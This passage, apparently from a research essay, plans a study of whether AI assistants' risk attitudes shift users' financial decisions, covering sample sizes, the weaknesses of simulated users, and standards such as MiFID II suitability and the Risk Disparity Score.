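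Those two recommendations were much further apart than many assistants' would be. Suppose the advice differed by one-tenth as much and people passed on the same share of it. The effect would then be 0.2146 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, researchers need it to be about 2.80 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are for reaching significance and 0.84 for doing so four times out of five. The standard error therefore has to fall to

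0.2146 / 2.80 = 0.0766

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the number needed is

n = 400 × (0.266 / 0.0766)² ≈ 4,800

The same steps give the numbers for other gaps:

| Gap in advice, compared with the pension experiment | Expected effect on volatility | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.15 points | about 50 |
| One-half | 1.07 | about 190 |
| One-quarter | 0.54 | about 770 |
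| One-tenth | 0.21 | about 4,800 |
| One-twentieth | 0.11 | about 19,300 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people. With 400 people, a study of the one-tenth gap would find a significant effect about one time in eight, so a null result would be very weak evidence that there is no effect.

The table covers only two groups. Adding the neutral, information-only and no-advice groups at the same size raises the total from 4,800 to 12,000 people. Detecting carry-over takes 25 times as many people if a fifth of the effect lasts and later choices are as noisy as the advised ones. With two groups, that means about 120,000 people for the one-tenth gap, but only 1,200 for the full gap. About 9% of Kirk and colleagues' participants dropped out over four weeks, so a study that needs 1,200 people at the end should start with around 1,320.

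It therefore makes sense to look for lasting change with strong settings first, and to use the intermediate ones to judge whether a weaker setting would have a proportionally smaller effect. Asking each person for several decisions also helps. If half the noise is chance variation among each person's answers, averaging four answers cuts the 4,800 to about 3,000.

The assistants people actually use may differ too little for this evaluation to detect an effect on users' decisions. In the token game, the certainty equivalents of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 0.4 tokens apart. With expression of 0.5 and pass-through of 0.37, their users' decisions would differ by 0.074 tokens on a gamble worth 10. If people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 tokens, detecting that difference would take more than 50,000 participants.

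The gap could be larger for retirement savings, where models with similar attitudes to risking tokens can differ more. Even an effect too small for anyone to notice could matter if it pushes millions of people in the same direction.

### Cheaper substitutes and how they mislead

Having models play the clients would be the cheapest option and would make a sample of 50,000 easy to obtain. It might work for some purposes. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with real ones using 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had profiles of the users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's. But similar ratings of assistants don't show that advice would change simulated clients' financial decisions by as much as it would change real clients'.

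*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive in their feedback. In an advice study, excessive cooperation would probably make the assistant's risk attitude appear to transfer more than it does. Too little variety would make the results look more precise than they are, so researchers who used those results to plan a human study would recruit too few people.

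The choice of model to simulate the customer can also change an assistant's success rate, by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The study had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the simulated customers matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least closely.

Simulators can also exaggerate differences in risk-taking. When GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor character in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), its average risk scores were 17.5, 40.2 and 63.4, respectively. The gap between rich and poor was more than four standard deviations, so the two groups barely overlapped. Risk-taking varies far more among real people with similar incomes. A simulated client's choices also reflect the risk attitude of the model playing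 her. If the same model is the adviser, the study would partly measure the model's consistency with itself.

Disagreement is the behaviour that matters most here, and researchers have begun to study it directly. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used models to play the users, label their reactions and code its text checks, with no human coding. If the models misjudge how people resist advice in the same way, this method could miss the error. Simulated users are better suited to the earlier check on the advice itself, where they can show that a bold version turns cautious after two objections.

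Logged conversations show what assistants recommend in ordinary use, to real people with real problems, but they usually end before the person decides. A reply such as "Thanks, I'll do that" is weak evidence that the user followed the advice. Users may also choose assistants that suit their existing risk attitudes, as they may with human advisers. If risk-tolerant people prefer one assistant and ask it about cryptocurrency, its logs will contain risky advice and risk-tolerant users even if it has influenced nobody.

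Comparing users before and after a model update avoids some of this problem, as the retirement of human advisers did in Canada. Suppose the average share in equities among an assistant's users rises from 50% to 53% after an update. If it rises from 50% to 52% among users of an assistant that did not change, the update might account for the remaining percentage point. This assumes that both groups responded alike to the market in the meantime and that the same people stayed with each assistant. Even then, the comparison measures the effect of the whole update. The new model may have a different risk attitude, but it may also explain index funds better.

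A company could improve on this by giving the new model to a random half of its users first. Developers are also best placed to run the full study, because they can steer their current models, while outside researchers can steer only models whose weights are public. Both the random release and the full study would require users' consent if the company expected one version to lead people to take more risk.

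### When a shift would be a fault

Suppose a participant valued the £20 gamble at £8 before she talked to the bold assistant and values it at £9.50 a month later. Whether the assistant harmed her depends on the standard used to judge the change. She has moved closer to the gamble's expected value of £10 but away from her earlier attitude. A financial regulator would probably not care, since she can afford to lose the money.

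Expected value is a good standard for small gambles that come up often. If she sells a hundred of them at £8 each, she gets £800. If she plays them all, she gets £1,000 on average and has only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than £800, so an assistant that talked her out of selling would be helping her. Expected value is a bad standard for large, one-off risks. A gamble with an even chance of tripling her life savings or losing them is worth one and a half times her savings on average, but an adviser who recommended it for that reason would be dangerous.

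Her own risk attitude is the natural standard for those larger decisions, because she has to live with the result. But it is hard to determine, because people's answers to risk questions are unstable, and some people ask for advice because they suspect they are too timid. A single answer given before the conversation is therefore too weak a benchmark. It would be better to ask her on several different days, with the odds and likely outcomes in front of her.

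Professional rules require advisers to consider both a client's attitude to risk and her circumstances. Under the European Union's MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances and ability to bear losses, and her goals and tolerance for risk. It may then recommend only what suits her. This should prevent a firm from recommending risky investments to a client who likes risk but needs her money next year. But 40% in shares and 70% in shares might both be suitable for the same person. An assistant could push all its users towards the riskier end of what is suitable for them without making any unsuitable recommendations, so a regulator checking cases one by one would miss the shift.

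*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers are as risk-averse or risk-seeking as they should be for the person described in the prompt. Models did reasonably well in simple situations and worse in complex economic decisions.

An earlier version under the same title, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), shows what that decline can look like. They gave two small open models 400 invented people and asked the models to classify each person's attitude, to invest $10 as that person would, and to choose between gambles and sure amounts. From the last task, they estimated how the model valued gains and losses:

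v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

A higher α means more appetite for risk over gains, and λ is the extra weight on losses. In the first task, Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. In the last task, its α was 1.22 for both women and men. OLMo 2 7B's α, β and λ were close to 1 for everyone, which is roughly what following the expected value would produce. The prompt stated each gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged this.

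The usefulness of such a score depends on which answers are counted as correct. Liu, Yang and Tam took the first task's results as reasonable because research has found women more risk-averse on average, and then used a model's classifications to train the models further. But an average difference between men and women doesn't justify calling nearly every woman cautious. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) holds instead that gender and country should not affect a person's risk score, and treats GPT-4o's higher scores for Nigerian and Indonesian profiles as a failure. A model that followed gender averages could look well aligned by the first approach and discriminatory by the second. The second is closer to what a client would want, since she can state her own risk tolerance rather than be assigned the average woman's.

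The Risk Disparity Score also rates the model's answers rather than the user's decisions. The proposed study could apply the same idea to people by measuring how far each participant's choice after receiving advice lies from the risk attitude she showed beforehand. If the cautious and bold groups move equally far from their earlier choices in opposite directions, the assistants have served both groups badly, even though the average shift across the two groups would be zero.

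Developers' documents mostly favour the user's judgement. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It generally favours the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them, and it treats needless caveats as a fault. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to give useful information on financial, legal and medical questions without giving regulated advice, and to avoid sycophancy.

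These documents discuss caution mainly in terms of refusals, warnings and tone. A model could drop every unnecessary warning, defer politely to the client and still recommend 40% in shares where another recommends 70%. Neither document sets a level of risk for such advice, so a developer would have to choose a level before holding its model to it.
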